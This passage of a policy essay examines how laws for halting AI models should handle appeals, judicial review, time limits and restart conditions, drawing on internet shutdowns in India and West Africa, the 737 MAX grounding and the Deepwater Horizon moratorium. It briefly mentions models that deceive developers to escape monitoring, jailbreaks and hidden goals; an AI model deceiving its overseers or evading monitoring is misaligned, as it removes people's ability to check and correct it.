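Under the American bill, only the company that received the order may petition the Secretary or the D.C. Circuit. A customer who had built a business on the model could try to sue under general administrative law, as Legion LegalTech did over the June order, but the government could reply that Congress had given that right only to the company. Companies and their users can want different things. For example, a company that has made a private deal with officials has no reason to appeal, which would leave its users with nobody to appeal for them.

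In India, by contrast, anyone aggrieved by a suspension may challenge it in a High Court. The Supreme Court required the authorities to publish their orders partly because people can hardly contest an order they have not seen.

West African users have won such cases at the Community Court of Justice of ECOWAS, the regional bloc. Senegal shut down internet services and social media platforms in June and July 2023. ASUTIC, an association of technology users, and its president, the IT consultant Ndiaga Gueye, sued over the shutdowns. Internet Society's *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression* reports that the court found violations of freedom of expression, access to information and the right to work. Both applicants could bring claims about expression and information, but only Gueye could bring them about work and assembly, presumably because those rights belong to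 individuals.

The ECOWAS Court has also ruled against other governments. It found Togo's 2017 internet shutdowns illegal in a case whose applicants included Amnesty International Togo, according to Access Now's *ECOWAS Court upholds digital rights, rules 2017 internet shutdowns in Togo illegal*. Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea* describes a ruling that four claimants won over Guinea's restrictions before a referendum and an election in 2020.

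These rulings would help AI users less than they help internet users. Olatayo, in *A Review of L’Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l’Information*, interprets the Senegal judgment to mean that people need internet access to enjoy many other rights. Someone who loses one chatbot but can switch to another has a much weaker claim of that kind. A business that depends on the halted model could more easily show a loss, so it might be reasonable to give the right to sue first to customers who can prove substantial harm.

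The Senegal judgment also came on 14 May 2025, nearly two years after the outages. The court could still condemn the shutdown, but it was too late to shorten it. Stanford Law School's *Filing on behalf of AfricTivistes and Two Senegalese Journalists Seeks Interim Measures* (2024) describes a second case over the same events, in which the applicants asked for interim measures to prevent further shutdowns. If a government halted an AI model, a temporary ruling in the first week could likewise help users more than a final victory a year later.

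### A judge before the order or after it

Americans argued about the role of judges when Congress considered emergency powers over the internet between 2009 and 2011. In spring 2009, Senators John Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cybersecurity emergency and limit or shut down traffic to and from compromised critical systems. *Groups Warn New Cybersecurity Bill Oversteps* (Corbin, 2009) reports that the early objections concerned the breadth of this power and its effect on privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, feared that the government could pressure internet providers to cut off service. Rockefeller's spokeswoman replied that the bill was meant to start a debate.

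Whoever interprets the phrase "critical infrastructure" decides which networks a power over it covers. In ZDNet's *US ‘kill switch’ Bill*, Berin Szoka of TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, complained that lawmakers were blocking courts from reviewing that decision. He argued that no definition, however tight, would prevent abuse "without meaningful judicial review". Congress passed none of these bills.

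The AI Kill Switch Act avoids that flaw because it does not bar judges from any question, so a company could argue in court that no covered incident had happened. Its weakness is that a judge gets involved only after the model has stopped. Under the bill, the company is always the side that has to sue, so it bears the burden of any delay.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but would prefer that it get a court's approval first. In October 2026 The Next Web reported on a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a demanding test, and preparing a court case might use up the hours in which a halt would do the most good.

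The older safety laws that Perez describes include both arrangements. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a district court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order when going to court first is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. The second arrangement, with a much shorter limit, looks more suitable for AI. Officials could act at once in an emergency but would have to persuade a judge to extend the halt.

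### What existing AI laws provide

Congress would find little to copy on halting AI in the AI laws already in force. Perez reviewed forty instruments and found seven with binding stopping requirements, meaning that they give a public authority the power to order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or make companies build in the ability to stop. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other 33 either do not cover halting or only recommend it.

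Of the seven, only the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of the two South Korean acts apply to a system in operation. Some of the others are far from a kill switch. California's, for example, requires a company that licenses its AI system to others to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

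The survey covers laws written mainly to govern AI, so it would leave out the export law that the June order rested on. A country with no AI shutdown law may therefore have plenty of power to halt a model but few rules about how to use that power.

South Korea spreads the power most widely, allowing the head of any central government agency to require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated institution supports the power. Many officials could also misuse the power, though its trigger is narrower than the loss-of-control clause in the American bill. Vietnam's agencies may require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators may order a provider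 to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

Only the EU AI Act has a binding provision on general-purpose models, the broad models that companies build other products on. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, 3 percent is $1.95 billion. The American bill's maximum fine of $20 million a day would take about 14 weeks to reach that amount.

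This European power applies to the model's availability on the market. The Act separately requires high-risk systems, such as those used to make important decisions about people, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure. It leaves using this to the organisation that uses the system and gives no public authority the right to do so. People affected by a high-risk system may complain to a national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

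None of these laws specifies who may restart a halted system or what evidence they need, though two failed Californian bills dealt with parts of the problem. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut down a model, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act of 2026 contained a limited restart rule. If a user twice expressed a credible personal crisis within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so no outsider would have taken part in the decision.

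California enacted S.B. 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The law gives the state no authority to interrupt the model after an incident.

### How a grounded aircraft returns to service

An order to halt a defective model is more like a product recall than an internet shutdown. The authorities act against one product, competing products stay available, and the manufacturer can try to fix the fault. Aviation regulators have used this kind of power for decades and have worked out what happens after a halt.

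The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two of the aircraft, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, had crashed. The order took effect immediately, and aircraft already in the air could continue only to their next planned landing. The FAA acted within days of the second crash, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. It was the last of the main regulators to act. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator had done so on 12 March.

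The fault was in the design of the 737 MAX. Flight-control software interacted badly with a sensor and with the pilots, and certification had not caught the problem. Replacing a part would not have fixed it, so Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review and recertify the aircraft. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after issuing it. An airworthiness directive then listed the corrective actions each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

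The FAA had set no expiry date, and the return to service depended on evidence that the danger was gone, not on the end of the accident investigation. The same was true of the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

The 737 MAX order had no time limit, unlike an Indian internet shutdown, but in practice it left much less room for abuse. Boeing could find out what it had to repair, and the FAA would have had trouble refusing an aircraft that met its published conditions. With restart conditions, a company with a real fault can find out how to get its product back, but they don't replace a time limit, which protects a company whose product was never dangerous.

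The American bill has neither. It would require the company to preserve the model's weights, but would not require the Secretary to state what would justify a restart. Perez proposes that every order give reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and name the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. The staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a similar course, but no law required it.

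Regulators can also have a product corrected without withdrawing it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature. It sent them a software update that added restrictions and driver alerts, and every car stayed on the road. A company that runs its model on its own computers could make such a fix more easily, and a law could require officials to consider such a fix before ordering a halt.

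The aviation precedent has limits. The two 737 MAX crashes were public, whereas evidence of a jailbreak or a hidden goal may stay inside a company or a government. Airlines have engineers who can question a manufacturer's account, and they can also draw on the work of independent investigators. Perez points out that businesses using AI models have no equivalent and cannot inspect the models they depend on. Foreign regulators were a further check on the FAA, because their decisions showed that suspicion of the 737 MAX was not limited to one government. In June 2026, only the US government acted against Anthropic's models. AI models also answer questions about politics, so officials may want to halt one because of what it tells people, a motive that hardly applies to aircraft.

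Proving that a fault has been fixed is also harder for AI. A regulator can check that an airline has installed new software and trained its pilots. Anthropic has said it probably could not rule out every jailbreak of Fable 5. Requiring a model to have no jailbreaks before it can restart would amount to a permanent ban, so the restart condition has to specify a level of risk that testers can measure. Without that threshold, officials could keep finding new faults for as long as they wanted the model offline.

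Safety regulators have also learned to look for hazards that remain after a system is stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The Canadian authorities responded with rules on securing parked trains. An AI agent may similarly have placed orders or scheduled tasks that go ahead after its model has stopped. The American bill preserves records that would help people find these orders and tasks, but it does not make anyone responsible for dealing with them.

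Product safety is a better precedent than internet shutdowns for how a halt should end, but we can learn much more from shutdowns about why a government might order a halt in bad faith.

### An order that came back

Winning in court may not end a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Drilling businesses sued, and a district court blocked the measure, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

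The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one to the same effect, so the companies still could not drill even though they had won their case. The district court held the department in contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees. In 2013 the appeals court reversed the contempt finding because the injunction had forbidden only the first moratorium.

The economic harm continued after the orders ended. According to research that Perez cites, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of this harm may have come from the spill itself and the stricter attitude that followed it, rather than from the moratorium.

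None of this shows that the department acted in bad faith. It had just seen a disaster and may well have believed a pause was necessary. But an official with worse motives could do the same to an AI company, answering each defeat in court with a slightly different order. Congress could make this harder by requiring any second order about the same incident to be based on new evidence, and by letting the judge who overturned the first order review the second before it takes effect.

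The judge's objection would also apply to some AI orders. If a government halted every leading model because one had misbehaved, it would be assuming that they all shared the fault, much as officials did with oil rigs in the moratorium. An order to halt a single model is easier to defend against this objection.

### What formal checks have achieved in India

India has more experience than any other democracy with legal limits on internet shutdowns, and the results are disappointing. The Supreme Court's *Anuradha Bhasin* ruling did not restore service in Kashmir. The court had received only some of the shutdown orders and accepted that public safety might still be at risk, so it told the authorities to issue new orders that followed its guidelines. When the government's lawyer said that blocking only social media was not feasible, the judges answered that the state should at least have tried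 to find out. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020), even a complete shutdown remained lawful if it was necessary, proportionate and not permanent.

A second case that year concerned the government's refusal to allow fast 4G connections in Kashmir during the Covid-19 pandemic. The court again did not decide whether the restriction was lawful and sent the complaint to a special committee. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court’s refusal to lift internet restrictions* criticises the judges for failing to apply their own ruling. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020) conclude that neither judgment meaningfully checked the executive, though both could help in later cases. They had represented one of the parties, so they were not neutral, but later events mostly support their conclusion.

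Three years after the ruling, Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* found that states often did not publish their orders and that some had not set up review committees. The 2024 rules wrote several of the court's requirements into law, but the same failures continued. SFLC.in's *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act* examined orders from 2025 and 2026 and found that officials in Uttar Pradesh, Manipur and Assam were still citing the rules that the new ones had replaced. A police chief in Bihar cited no law. Orders in Assam applied "until further orders", despite the 15-day limit, and the authorities had not published most orders nationwide.

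Officials can also defeat the purpose of a time limit by repeatedly renewing an order. After violence broke out in Manipur in May 2023, the state renewed its internet shutdown every five days, copying the same justification from one order to the next. The shutdown was one of the longest in Indian history.

The checks have had some effect. Manipur restored limited service after a High Court intervened in June 2023. Orders in Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 cited the correct rule and defined their reach by distance or by individual cell towers, although the reasons they gave remained vague. India's shutdowns also fell from 96 in 2023 to 60 in 2024, the lowest number in eight years, according to The Hindu's *Internet shut down 60 times in 2024, fewer than last year* (2024). The new rules cannot explain that fall, because they took effect only on 22 November 2024. The record may make the checks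 look weaker than they are, because nobody can count the shutdowns that officials considered but dropped for fear of a court case.

International rulings have had a similarly mixed effect. The ECOWAS court condemned Togo in 2020 and fined it, as Toussi recounts in an article for the African internet policy organisation CIPESA. Five years later, Togo throttled connections and blocked messaging apps after protests.

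Most of these checks failed because they relied on the officials who had ordered the shutdown to publish the order, review it or admit that it had expired. SFLC.in notes that the rules contain no meaningful penalty for officials who do not publish. The 24-hour confirmation rule is better designed because an unconfirmed order lapses without anyone having to act. An expiry date in an AI law could work the same way if the law expressly allowed the company to restart its model when the order expired. The company would be able to do so and, unless officials had some other way to pressure it, would have a strong financial reason to.
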